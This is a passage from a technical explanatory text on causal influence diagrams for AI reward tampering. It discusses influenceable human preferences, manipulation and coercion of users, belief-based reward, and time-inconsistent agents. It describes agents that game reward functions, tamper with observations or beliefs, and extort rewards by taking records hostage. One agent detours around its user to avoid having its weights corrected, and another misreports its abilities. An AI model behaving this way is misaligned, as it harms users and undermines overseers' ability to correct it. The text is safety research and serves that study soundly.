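When Θ^R_* is fixed, "the intended reward function" refers to one thing. If the user wanted diamonds in the morning but wants rocks in the evening, the phrase could refer to either wish. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* introduces this problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what Alice wants now, but if it orders the food,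 it breaks its promise to her earlier self.

In a diagram, the analyst answers this question by choosing which human state has an arrow to the reward. The paper's example of Bob shows how much depends on the choice. At each step, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his original state rates each showing at −100. A showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, five steps of conspiracy theories have these totals:

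| Whose preferences rate each step | Arrow to the reward at step t | Total for five showings | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step | from H_t | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | show them |
| Bob's at the end | from the last human state | 500 | show them |
| Bob's at the start | from H_1 | −500 | do nothing |

The arrow from the last human state to an early reward runs backwards in time. This is acceptable for a utility node, which only scores the episode, as long as the agent does not observe that score during the episode. If a three-step diagram had an information link from R_1 to A_2, the arrows A_2 → H_3 → R_1 ⇢ A_2 would form a cycle.

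According to the paper, rating each step by the preferences held at that step resembles what recommender systems do when they maximize clicks over time. Over n steps, the conspiracy theories earn 100(n − 2), so the system gains from showing them only when n is at least 3. A planning horizon of fewer than three steps would therefore protect Bob, but it would not protect users from clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses users' trust only later. A recommender that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it ignores that loss.

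Rating by people's final preferences is closer to how language models are usually trained on human comparisons, since people judge a response after reading it. Rating this way also gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence people. In Bob's case, a single showing is enough, because Bob rates it at +100 once he is converted.

Using the initial preferences removes the arrow from later human states to the reward, but it can cause what the paper calls lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. The same objective can also push someone away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant guided by his initial preferences would encourage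 him to become a poet and keep him writing, even though each step would be worth −10 by the preferences he has by then.

We also can't identify the right choice from the numbers. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with a running programme that a beginner dreads and later comes to love, the states, actions and ratings could be the same, yet many people would side with the later preferences. The paper draws the same conclusion by retelling Bob's example with a different story, in which the influence may even seem desirable.

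The paper compares eight objectives, several of which try to be more careful. One rates each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing, so its diagram needs duplicate human nodes for that hypothetical history. This objective allows for natural growth but doesn't aim to help people improve beyond it. Another permits only policies that leave the natural development of preferences unchanged. The strictest permits a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Bob's original preferences then rule out all conspiracy theories, but the beginner's initial dread would also rule out the running programme. In many of the paper's examples, the cautious objectives permit only inaction.

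*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concludes that all eight objectives either invite undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. It still offers guarded optimism, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. Drawing the arrow into the intended reward is therefore a value judgment, and the analyst's reasons for it belong beside the diagram.

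A designer can also try to prevent an agent from gaining reward through the changes it causes in people. They train a reward model on people's ratings, freeze it, and train an agent against it. Any ratings collected after people have seen this agent's work are used only to train a new agent. If each agent pursues only its own reward, no path leads from an agent's action through a person to that agent's reward.

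The people may still change. Retraining the reward model may not undo lock-in, because people with altered preferences may ask for more of the same. The frozen model can also reflect weaknesses that raters had from the beginning. If they tended to prefer flattering answers, the new agent can earn reward by flattery without changing anyone's mind. It is then gaming the reward function, and this would not appear as a path through H_t.

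### Teaching, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a robot tells its user that some of the diamonds in the warehouse are glass. If this is true, the user gives better feedback. The robot could instead teach the user how to tell diamonds from glass, or make the claim up because glass is easier to carry. In each case, the robot's words change the user's state, which changes the feedback and then the reward, along the path A_1 → H_2 → D_2 → R_2.

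Splitting H_t into beliefs and preferences helps with some cases. A belief about whether a stone is glass can be right or wrong, so the analyst can ask whether the belief would have been different if the stone had been. This resembles the test for a camera with a photograph over its lens. The true warning and the lesson pass, and the invented story fails. However, a robot can also mislead its user by carefully selecting true statements, each of which would pass the test. Preferences have no such test, because nothing in the warehouse determines whether the user is right to like diamonds.

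Sometimes this path is the purpose of the system. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a question and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Everitt and colleagues draw the user's judgment as a node between the arguments and the rewards. The debaters are meant to persuade the user, and the graph is the same whether they use evidence or tricks. Each debater is supposed to expose the other's tricks, but whether this works depends on the abilities of the debaters and the user.

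In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues place the user's preferences between an AI system's behavior and the user's feedback. They point out that the incentive to manipulate those preferences exists even in a single interaction, because a person has to see a post before deciding whether to like it. A helper AI that points out errors and manipulation attempts may make manipulation harder, but it does not remove the path from behavior through preferences to feedback. The first system also has an incentive to deceive the helper, and the two may even cooperate against the person.

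The same post compares two ways of dealing with the influence on preferences. One is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for making preferences differ from what they would have been under some baseline, such as inaction. If the calm series is the baseline in the recommender example, the angry series earns 3 more clicks, so it would still lead by 6 to 5 after a penalty of 2 for making the reader angry. A penalty above 3 would put the calm series ahead. The influenced opinions remain on a path to the objective because the penalty depends on them. The system may therefore try to stop a reader from developing a new interest if that interest would count as a departure from the baseline.

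A path-specific objective evaluates the posts as if the reader's opinions had developed under the baseline. The angry series then scores 4 and the calm series 5, and the designer has no penalty to tune. The system also gains nothing by keeping the reader's opinions from changing, since their actual opinions no longer affect its score. To use this objective, the designer needs a model of how opinions would develop under the baseline. Ward and colleagues also note that the objective doesn't prevent echo chambers, which can form without any attempt to create them.

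Ward and colleagues define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. The path rule helps with intent, because it shows where an agent may have a reason to influence someone. Whether the influence is covert depends on how it works, such as whether it bypasses the person's reasoning. A commenter on the post objected that any message may play on somebody's biases, so nobody can draw this line objectively. An analyst who wants to forbid manipulation but permit teaching still has to draw that line in the conditions that accompany the diagram.

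### The human as a second decision-maker

In the fourth drawing, the human has their own decision nodes and utility. The result is a multi-agent influence diagram, in which each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. The arrows into the human's decision are information links, so other agents can affect that decision only by changing what the human knows when choosing. The diagram can therefore represent a true warning or a threat, but a drug that changes how the human chooses still needs a node like H_t.

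Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the simplest case, because the human and the agent share the same rewards. Everitt and colleagues call the human's fixed preferences Θ^H. The nodes for the last action and reward are:

| Node | Type | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Θ^H | chance | none |
| A^H_2 | human's decision | dotted links from S_2 and Θ^H |
| A_2 | agent's decision | dotted links from S_2 and the human's earlier action |
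| S_3 | chance | S_2, A_2, A^H_2 |
| R_3 | shared utility | S_3, Θ^H |

The human needs no information link from the rewards because they already know Θ^H.

Drawing the human as a decision node or a chance node changes what they are assumed to do. Suppose a person values a diamond at 1 and a rock at 0.6. On their own trip they can carry either one diamond or two rocks, and a robot will then bring ten objects of whichever kind it saw them carry. If they consider only their own trip, they carry the rocks, which are worth 1.2, and the robot's ten rocks bring the total to 1.2 + 6 = 7.2. If they also consider the robot's response, they carry the diamond, for a total of 1 + 10 = 11. A chance node could represent a person who always considers only their own trip, while a decision node represents a person whose best choice depends on the robot's policy and who may therefore teach the robot.

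The robot may have a reason to steer the person's choice, along the path A_1 → S_2 ⇢ A^H_2 → S_3 → R_3, but only towards results it expects to be better by the person's own preferences. This limit no longer holds if the robot can change those preferences, or if its reward differs from the person's utility.

When a human and an agent have separate utilities, the agent can coerce the human into giving it reward, as in a story from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report. A household robot receives rewards from a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it receives less than the maximum reward. The signal is genuine, and the owner understands the situation and dislikes it as much as they would have before.

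The report treats this as a failure of the human to provide correct rewards. If the human is drawn as a decision-maker, the owner's behavior makes sense. If the owner loses 5 units of utility when a record is broken and 1 when they give an undeserved reward, they do better by pressing the button. The robot's action A_1 affects its reward R_2 through the path A_1 → S_2 ⇢ A^H_2 → R_2. If the robot knew the owner would never give in, it would gain nothing by breaking records, even though the graph would be the same. Its incentive depends on the owner's policy, which a multi-agent diagram leaves open.

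An agent can influence people other than its own users. Ward (2021) considers agents that learn from different people and affect each other's results in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. Suppose two companies share a warehouse, and each has a robot that learns from that company's manager. One robot might stage a display that convinces the other company's manager to ask for rocks, so that the rival robot leaves the diamonds alone.

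Ward defines an incentive to manipulate by two graphical conditions. A path must lead from the manipulating agent's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward, and another must lead from the manipulator's decision to the target's reward. In the warehouse, the first path is

robot M's action → manager T's feedback → robot T's action → robot M's reward,

where T marks the targets. The second path leads from robot M's action to the reward that manager T and robot T share.

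These conditions identify situations where manipulation is possible, but they also cover honest influence, because they don't require the target to lose anything or hold a false belief. If robot M truthfully warns the other manager that the floor is about to collapse, both paths are present, even though both companies may benefit. Ward presents the conditions as a statement of the problem, without experiments or a solution, so they are best used to find influences that need closer examination.

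### What speaks for each drawing

Leaving the human out keeps the diagram small and puts every way of changing the reward function, including ways the analyst has not thought of, on the same kind of path. This works for a first check of whether the agent can change the reward function, as long as the state includes any lasting effect on the user.

Assuming that the user's wishes are fixed gives the analyst a definite standard for judging both the reward function and the feedback. The assumption is reasonable when a task is short and has little to do with the user's values, such as sorting stones for an afternoon. It also lets the analyst ask whether an agent learns what the user wants without having to decide which of the user's wishes should count.

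It is better to draw the human's state as changeable for recommenders, chatbots and other systems whose output people read or hear before judging it. A diagram with fixed wishes would rule out an influence on people that is part of how these systems work. However, a changeable state requires the designer to say which changes are acceptable and whose preferences to use when rating the result.

Drawing the human as a decision-maker is worthwhile when people respond to the agent's policy, as they do when they teach, bargain or face threats. This requires an assumption about how well they reason, and the path theorem for single decisions no longer applies directly. A diagram can also give the human both a state, H_t, and a decision, A^H_t, with an information link from H_t to A^H_t for what they know of their own preferences. If the agent can also impair the human's judgment, the analyst has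 to replace the decision with a chance node that depends on H_t, because a drugged person, for example, may no longer choose what serves their own utility.

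## Adding nodes for the agent's beliefs

If a robot tapes a photograph of diamonds over the camera, the reward program rewards it for diamonds that aren't there. But the robot remembers taping up the photograph, so it still believes that the corner is empty. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the image.

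Everitt and Hutter discuss this proposal in both versions of their paper but draw it differently. In the 2019 drawing, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its observations. The 2021 drawing has separate nodes for the agent's beliefs and for the program that computes them, and it shows a new possible goal for the agent, keeping that program from changing.

### Hibbard's proposal

The agent starts by inferring a model of the world from its history h, the record of its actions and observations so far. It picks the program q that best explains this history:

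λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions, and the prior ρ(q) favours short programs. The program has internal variables for things the agent may not see, and z stands for one possible sequence of their values. The utility of the history is an average over these sequences:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

Suppose the image shows a diamond, and the utility is 1 if the corner really holds a diamond. The robot has just taped up a photograph, so its model gives a real diamond a probability of only 0.02. The expected utility is therefore 0.02, even though the image shows a diamond. The history has to include the robot's actions, because without a record of the taping, a real diamond might be the best explanation of the image.

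Hibbard based the idea on his own motives. When his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are doing, not about what he currently sees. When he watches a film on television, he knows the events are make-believe, so they don't change his beliefs about the real world.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model. *Model-based Utility Functions* therefore has the designer supply a specification, such as pictures and a description of a diamond, which the agent later matches to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or keep exploring. The proposal also requires the designer to know something about the environment in advance, which is reasonable for a warehouse but not for an arbitrary world.

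One of the paper's two worked examples shows the effect in numbers. A hidden bit takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous guess matches the bit. It can watch the bit, or it can switch on a delusion box and choose what it sees. The paper counts three predictable steps out of four, so an agent that watches earns (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 per step on average. An agent that keeps the box on has to guess blindly and earns 0.5. The table adds an agent that earns reward when its guess matches the observed bit, which it can arrange at every step with the box:

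| What the guess has to match | Average reward when watching | Average reward with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| the observed bit | 0.875 | 1 |
| the hidden bit, as the agent's model represents it | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Belief-based reward removes the reason to fake diamonds, but it doesn't always give the agent a reason to keep its lens clean. The agent in the second row needs to look only once after each possible change, and could leave the box on the rest of the time without losing anything. More generally, according to the paper, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world gains nothing from further observations.

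### The 2019 drawing puts beliefs in the state nodes

Everitt and Hutter implement the proposal in the 2019 version of their paper by slightly changing how the agent plans. For each policy it might follow, the agent simulates future states and observations. An ordinary agent adds up R(O_k), the reward for each simulated observation, while the modified agent adds up R(S_k), the reward for each simulated state.

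The diagram accordingly has an arrow to R_3 from S_3 but not from O_3. Because the diagram shows the agent's subjective view, S_3 stands for the state that the agent's current model predicts. The arrow therefore means that the agent scores its own predictions, not that the reward program has access to the real warehouse.

The only path from the lens to a reward is now

A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → R_3,

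where Θ^O_2 is the observation parameter. The path passes through the agent's own action, so by the information rule the agent can gain from changing its view only if the change makes the view more informative. Everitt and Hutter conclude that an agent with belief-based reward has no incentive to tamper with its reward function's input.

On the grid with the fake-diamond tile, an agent that scores predicted states delivers the real diamond even in long episodes. It predicts that the fakes would leave the goal area empty, so it expects no points for them.

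This conclusion assumes that the reward function reads the predicted state without error and that nothing can change the model that makes the predictions. The diagram shows neither assumption, but the 2019 version discusses both in the text. People may be unable to interpret the numbers inside a trained agent, and what those numbers represent may change as the agent learns. The agent may also represent the photograph and the diamonds together, with no clear boundary between them. A reward model trained on these numbers would have to identify the ones that represent real diamonds and track any changes in how the agent represents them.

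### The 2021 drawing separates the belief from the model

In the 2021 version, the agent's belief state B_t has its own node. It summarizes everything in the history that helps the agent predict what it will observe:

P(O_{t+1:m} | O_{1:t}, A_{1:t}, π) = P(O_{t+1:m} | B_t, π).

B_t might be a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the warehouse, or the internal numbers of a neural network with a memory. The reward is R(B_t; Θ^R), so the reward function takes the belief state as input. Another node, Θ^PM_t, stands for the predictive model, the program that computes the belief state and uses it to make predictions.

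| Node | Arrows into it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Θ^PM_2 | Θ^PM_1, S_1, A_1 | the predictive model after training or interference |
| B_2 | B_1, A_1, O_2, a predictive model | the belief after the second image |
| R_2 | B_2, Θ^R | the reward for that belief |
| A_2 | dotted links from B_2 and Θ^PM_2 | the next action |

The predictive model can change during the episode, so the analyst has to specify which version computes each belief. A superscript gives the step the model comes from. B_3^1 is the belief the model from step 1 would compute at step 3, and R_3^1 is the reward for that belief. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard's later book, similarly uses the model inferred from the history so far to score longer, imagined histories.

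The main 2021 diagram omits the observations and has arrows directly from the states to the beliefs. An analyst who wants to check for input tampering has to put the observations back, as the paper's appendix does. The diagram then contains the path

A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → B_2 → R_2.

This path doesn't pass through a later action, so the path rule no longer excludes an incentive to change the view. Whether that incentive exists depends on how the reward function uses the belief.

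Suppose the robot is 60 percent sure that a diamond is in the corner. A clear view would settle the question, and covering the lens would leave its confidence at 60 percent. Three reward functions lead to three different preferences:

| Reward for the belief | Expected reward with a clear view | Reward with the lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| the probability itself | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
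| 1 if the probability is above 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 if the probability is above 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

With the low threshold, the robot has a reason to cover its lens, even though it never believes anything false. It already earns full reward and could only lose it by looking. The 2019 diagram cannot represent this incentive because its rewards depend on the predicted state, not on how sure the robot will be.

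### One belief in two encodings

A further problem is that the reward can depend on how the predictive model represents a belief. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent is 90 percent sure that the world is in state 1, not state 2. One model represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first entry gives 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, although the agent's belief is the same.

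In state 1, the diamond is in the goal area. The robot will be 90 percent sure of state 1 if it pushes the diamond and 10 percent sure if it leaves the diamond alone.

| Predictive model | Belief and reward after pushing | Belief and reward after leaving it | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original | (0.9, 0.1), reward 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9), reward 0.1 | push |
| the new one | (0.1, 0.9), reward 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1), reward 0.9 | leave it |

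Now suppose routine training will replace the original model with the new one after step 1. The robot at step 1 scores the future with its original model. If it lets the training go ahead, it will leave the diamond alone at step 2, which the original model scores at 0.1. If it prevents the training, it will push the diamond, for a score of 0.9. It would therefore give up as much as 0.8 in reward to keep its model. In the diagram, this incentive follows the path

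A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3,

where B_3 and R_3 are computed with the model from step 1.

The information rule doesn't rule out this incentive, even though the path passes through the robot's own later action. The rule depends on the robot having the same goal at both steps, but after the change of encoding, its goal at step 2 is the opposite of its goal at step 1. The 2021 diagram therefore represents the robot at each step as a separate decision-maker, which makes steering the later robot's choice a form of control. An agent that plans as if its model will never change lacks this incentive.

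Changing the reward function along with the model would also solve the problem. If the reward function read the second entry after the update, the robot would still push the diamond and earn 0.9. Hibbard's specifications are meant to work this way, by letting the agent match "diamond" to its model again whenever the model changes. The encoding problem arises when the reward function keeps reading the same position in the list.

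*Model-based Utility Functions* does not draw this path because it treats learning as separate from the agent's choices. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function. One assumption is that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof doesn't cover updates to the predictive model in the same way, because the agent can't use the old model's forecasts to tell whether a new model is more accurate and has to judge that from past observations. In the 2021 diagram, an action can affect whether the update happens, so a forward-looking agent can have a reason to prevent it.

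### When belief-based reward still works

An agent that doesn't try to preserve or alter its predictive model may still tamper with the inputs to its reward function. In the 2021 version, Everitt and Hutter give two conditions for belief-based reward to solve this problem.

The reward function must interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the reward function misinterprets. For example, if a reward model has learned to treat a certain pattern in a neural network as "diamond in the corner", and the same pattern also appears when the robot looks at a bright lamp, the robot can earn reward by looking at the lamp. The robot is then gaming the reward function, even though it has no false beliefs and hasn't tampered with its model.

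The history must also contain evidence of whether the task is done, because a belief state can hold only what the agent could infer from its past actions and observations. If glass and diamond look the same in every image and weigh the same in the robot's gripper, a reward function that depends only on the robot's beliefs can't distinguish delivering diamond from delivering glass.

Even when such evidence exists, training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if that fact could affect what the agent observes later. The grid meets this condition. The agent begins with a clear view and can later remove any fakes. A model that tracked only the fakes would then predict the wrong picture, so training favours a model that also tracks where the real diamond is.

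The reward function can also encourage the agent to collect evidence by giving reward only when the agent is confident that the task is complete. The 0.95 threshold does this because the robot gets no reward until it has looked. But a robot that could never become 95 percent sure would have no reason to deliver the diamond.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his proposal requires an accurate model but argues that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer to worries about badly mistaken agents, but it doesn't resolve the encoding problem, because the two models in that problem are equally accurate and differ only in the order in which they write the probabilities.

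A reward function of the whole history can do anything a belief-based one can, because the belief state contains no information that isn't in the history. But the belief state is shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan. In 2021 Everitt and Hutter left open which kind of reward function is easier to design or train.

### Tampering with beliefs and memories

Everitt and Hutter argue that the agents in their paper would not change their own beliefs to get more reward, even when beliefs determine the reward. In the 2019 version, they compare such a change to entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the belief that the world is perfect. They argue that the agents would refuse the offer because they choose actions by their current beliefs about future states, not by what they will believe later.

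To see the difference in the encoding example, suppose the robot can also install a model that writes (1, 0) whatever happens. With that model, the robot would have no reason to push the diamond, so assume it leaves the diamond alone.

| Model in use after step 1 | What the robot does next | Score according to the original model | Reward for the belief it then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | pushes the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 |
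| entries reversed | leaves it | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| always writes (1, 0) | leaves it | 0.1 | 1 |

A robot that scores plans by its original model keeps that model, but one that maximizes the reward for its future beliefs installs the model that always writes (1, 0), even though the diamond stays where it was. In the second robot's diagram, the new model computes the belief that earns the reward, which creates the path A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → B_2 → R_2. A footnote in the 2019 version describes this design as the way to build an agent that would tamper with its beliefs.

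Drawing beliefs inside an influence diagram raises a difficulty, since the diagram itself represents what the agent believes. A full drawing would need a node containing the diagram, which would contain the same node, and so on. Everitt and Hutter feared in 2019 that this would confuse more than it clarified, so they drew the agent's memory instead. The information node I_t holds whatever the agent remembers at step t, normally its record of past states, actions and rewards. Its distribution in the appendix is

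P(I_t | I_{t−1}, S_t, O_t, R_t).

The arrow from S_t is there only to represent tampering. In ordinary use, the memory changes because the agent observes something, but a robot could also drive to the computer that stores its memory and erase part of it. The relevant path is

A_1 → S_2 → I_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The memory affects the reward only through the robot's next action, so by the information rule, the robot's only reason to change its memory is to make it more informative.

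For example, suppose the robot delivers a diamond to a corner with a weak floor and sees it fall through. If the robot remembers this, it will fetch another diamond and earn a reward of 1 at the last step. If it erases the memory, it will believe the job is done, stand still, and earn 0. The robot can predict both outcomes when it decides whether to erase the memory, so it keeps the memory.

According to the 2019 version, information nodes cover many kinds of belief tampering but not all. An agent's beliefs depend on both its memory and the model that interprets the memory. The change of encoding leaves I_2 unchanged, so an information node cannot represent it. The 2021 diagram can represent this change because it has a separate node for Θ^PM.

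These arguments concern agents that plan with a model of the world. The 2019 version notes that the question may be subtler for agents that learn which actions to take without predicting what will follow. The answer also depends on which programs the analyst counts as the agent. Engineers often train one program, a policy optimizer, to find actions that do well in a simulated world that another program has learned. The optimizer may exploit an error in the simulation, such as a false prediction that a diamond appears whenever the robot spins in place. If the analyst draws the optimizer as the agent and the simulation as part of its environment, the agent has an incentive to exploit the simulation. An agent made up of both programs has no incentive to deceive itself. Everitt and Hutter expected such exploitation to be less dangerous than other failures, since it usually makes the robot ineffective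 in the real world.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Some analyses need one model inside another, especially when a robot is wrong about what its user knows. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, avoid endless nesting by using a set of labelled diagrams. Each diagram comes with a list of the probabilities that each participant assigns to the diagrams in the set. Because the list refers to diagrams by their labels, two diagrams can be enough to represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

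In their example, a person tests whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly. The system has high ability with probability 0.1 and low ability otherwise, and the person can see which. The system gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person gets 1 for deploying the system if it is honest, −5 for deploying it if it is dishonest, and 0 for not deploying it. The system believes in a different diagram, in which the person can't see its ability and wants to keep highly capable systems out of use.

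In the true situation, the person deploys the system only if its report is correct, so an honest system earns 1. Under its mistaken diagram, the system always reports low ability and expects to earn 1. It actually earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, because the person catches the false report whenever the system's ability is high. A single diagram of both the world and the system's beliefs cannot show both the system's plan and why that plan fails.

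Foxabbott and colleagues don't define one graph for the whole structure, so an analyst has to apply the path rule to each diagram inside it separately. They also assume that each participant knows its own beliefs at the start. The formalism therefore suits a robot that misjudges its user better than one that edits its own future beliefs. To represent the second robot, the analyst would probably have to treat its later self as another participant.

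### When to include belief nodes

Most reward diagrams don't need belief nodes. If the reward program has its own camera or reads a database, the agent's beliefs affect the reward only through its actions. The dotted arrows into each action already represent what the agent knows, so a belief node there would only summarize the same information. Belief nodes also make the diagram grow quickly. If the model at each step needs a separate belief node for that step and every later one, a three-step diagram needs six and a ten-step diagram needs 55.

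An information node is useful when the agent can affect its own memory, for example by writing notes to read later or deleting its logs. The node lets the diagram show whether the agent lost a fact or never observed it. One information node per step is enough as long as the program that interprets the notes stays the same.

Belief nodes are necessary when the reward function takes the agent's internal state as input. They let the analyst check whether the reward function rewards uncertainty, as the 0.5 threshold does, and whether a particular belief state could cause it to give the wrong reward. If the predictive model also keeps learning while the reward function stays fixed, the diagram needs a Θ^PM node at each step to show that the agent may resist its own training. A single Θ^PM node is enough if the model is frozen throughout the episode and no action can affect it.

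## Choosing whose plan the diagram shows

A diagram with a single decision-maker assumes that all of the agent's actions serve the same goal. This assumption can fail when the reward function changes during the episode. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot whose program rewards both rocks and diamonds up to a certain step and only diamonds afterward. The robot may bring in rocks before that step and then remove them to make room for diamonds. Its behavior is time-inconsistent because the change in its reward function leads it to undo its own work. The analyst has to decide whether the robot that chooses A_2 is the same decision-maker as the robot that chose A_1.

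### Rewards judged from different steps

The answer depends on which rewards the agent tries to increase. To tell them apart, the analyst can extend the notation R_2^1 to any pair of steps:

R_t^k = R(S_t; Θ^R_k).

This is the reward for the state at step t, as judged by the reward function in force at step k. Suppose the weights start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent switches the rock weight to +1 during the first step. If each step of the diagram stands for many moves, the rewards might be:

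| Judged by the function from | S_1: goal area empty | S_2: one diamond | S_3: one diamond, two rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | R_1^1 = 0 | R_2^1 = 1 | R_3^1 = −1 |
| step 2 | R_1^2 = 0 | R_2^2 = 1 | R_3^2 = 3 |
| step 3 | R_1^3 = 0 | R_2^3 = 1 | R_3^3 = 3 |

The standard agent maximizes the rewards it receives, which lie on the table's diagonal and total 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. It is a single decision-maker because at every step it pursues the rewards it will receive, whichever function produces them.

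An agent that plans with its current reward function maximizes a row instead. At step 1 it values this plan at 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Leaving the weights unchanged and the rocks outside would be worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it has no reason to switch the weight. In the graph, the rewards it maximizes have Θ^R_1, not Θ^R_2, as a parent, which removes the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2. The agent can't change Θ^R_1 because it was fixed before the agent acted.

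Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimization and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent must be able to apply its reward function to imagined states. On the grid, the designer can arrange this by giving the agent the reward formula and telling it which tiles hold the weights. This is harder to arrange for agents that learn which actions bring reward without building an explicit model of the world. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter saw no way for such agents to separate predicting an outcome from judging it, and left this as an open question.

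A designer could also tell the agent to use the first row of the table at every step. All its actions would then serve one goal, so the diagram would need only one decision-maker. But the agent would have to remember the initial function, and that memory could change. It would be planning with its current memory of the initial function, which raises the same problem.

### The agent that foresees its successor

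An agent that plans with its current function has different goals at step 1 and step 2 if the function changes in between. The analyst can draw this as a multi-agent influence diagram, with one agent per step:

| Node | Belongs to | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| A_1 | agent 1 | dotted links from S_1 and Θ^R_1 |
| A_2 | agent 2 | dotted links from S_2 and Θ^R_2 |
| R_3^1 | agent 1 | S_3, Θ^R_1 |
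| R_3^2 | agent 2 | S_3, Θ^R_2 |

Both agents are the same physical robot. The diagram now contains the path

A_1 → Θ^R_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → R_3^1.

The first action can change the reward function, the new function determines what agent 2 tries to do, and agent 2's action changes a state that agent 1 cares about. Since A_2 belongs to another decision-maker, the information rule doesn't exempt this path. Agent 1 may therefore have an instrumental goal of preserving its reward function, even though none of its own rewards depend directly on Θ^R_2.

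The 2021 version calls an agent that plans this way TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. The agent finds its plan by backwards induction. It starts at the last decision and works out what its successor would do there for every possible state and reward function. It then moves back one step, chooses the best action given those answers, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

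The goal of preserving the function is useful when the function is right, because the agent will guard it against hackers and avoid damaging it by accident. But the same goal makes the agent resist correction when the function is wrong.

### The agent that ignores the change

A TI-ignoring agent also plans with its current reward function, but it chooses A_1 as though it would control all later actions and use them to serve that function. In the diagram of its plan, A_2 therefore belongs to agent 1. If the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about transitions, the analyst can cut the link Θ^R_2 ⇢ A_2. This removes the preservation path, so the agent no longer has the goal of preserving its reward function.

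In reality, the robot at step 2 will follow Θ^R_2. The 2019 version therefore uses two diagrams for this agent. The first shows reality. It is the same as the diagram for the TI-considering agent and still contains the preservation path. The second shows the assumptions under which the agent's action is optimized. An analyst who analyzed the first diagram instead of the second would wrongly conclude that the agent has an incentive to protect its reward function.

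Everitt and Hutter call the second diagram the agent's belief, but explain that they mean only the model the agent optimizes against. If asked, the agent could correctly predict that its function will change, and still choose actions using a calculation that ignores the change.

The three kinds of agent differ in two respects:

| Agent | Rewards that A_1 serves | Rewards that A_1 assumes A_2 will serve |
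|---|---|---|
| standard | R_2^2, R_3^3 | R_3^3 |
| TI-considering | R_2^1, R_3^1 | R_3^2 |
| TI-ignoring | R_2^1, R_3^1 | R_3^1 |

The choice also arises when the agent's predictive model can change. An agent can consider changes to its model while ignoring changes to its reward function, or the reverse.

### Both agents on the grid

On the 2021 grid, the agent starts with the wrong weights and the user can correct them. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds.

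For example, suppose the weights start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and the episode lasts 20 steps. A short route past the user leaves the goal area filled for the last 10 steps. A detour takes two more steps, so the goal area is filled for only 8. To keep the sums simple, the agent gets reward only for the finished arrangement.

| Route | What the agent ends up delivering | Total by the starting weights | Total the TI-ignoring agent plans for | Total by the user's weights |
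|---|---|---|---|---|
| past the user | the diamond | −10 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 10 |
| round the user | three rocks | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 | −24 |

The TI-considering agent foresees that if it takes the short route, the user will correct its weights and its successor will then deliver the diamond. It values the short route at −10 and the detour at 24, so it takes the detour. The TI-ignoring agent values the short route at 30 and the detour at 24, so it takes the short route to fetch rocks. It meets the user on the way, and after the correction it delivers the diamond instead.

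This good result depends on where the user stands. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids correction nor looks for it, so it would deliver rocks too if the short route did not pass the user. It is just as indifferent to harmful changes, and would walk over a tile that reverses one of the weights if that tile lay on the shortest route.

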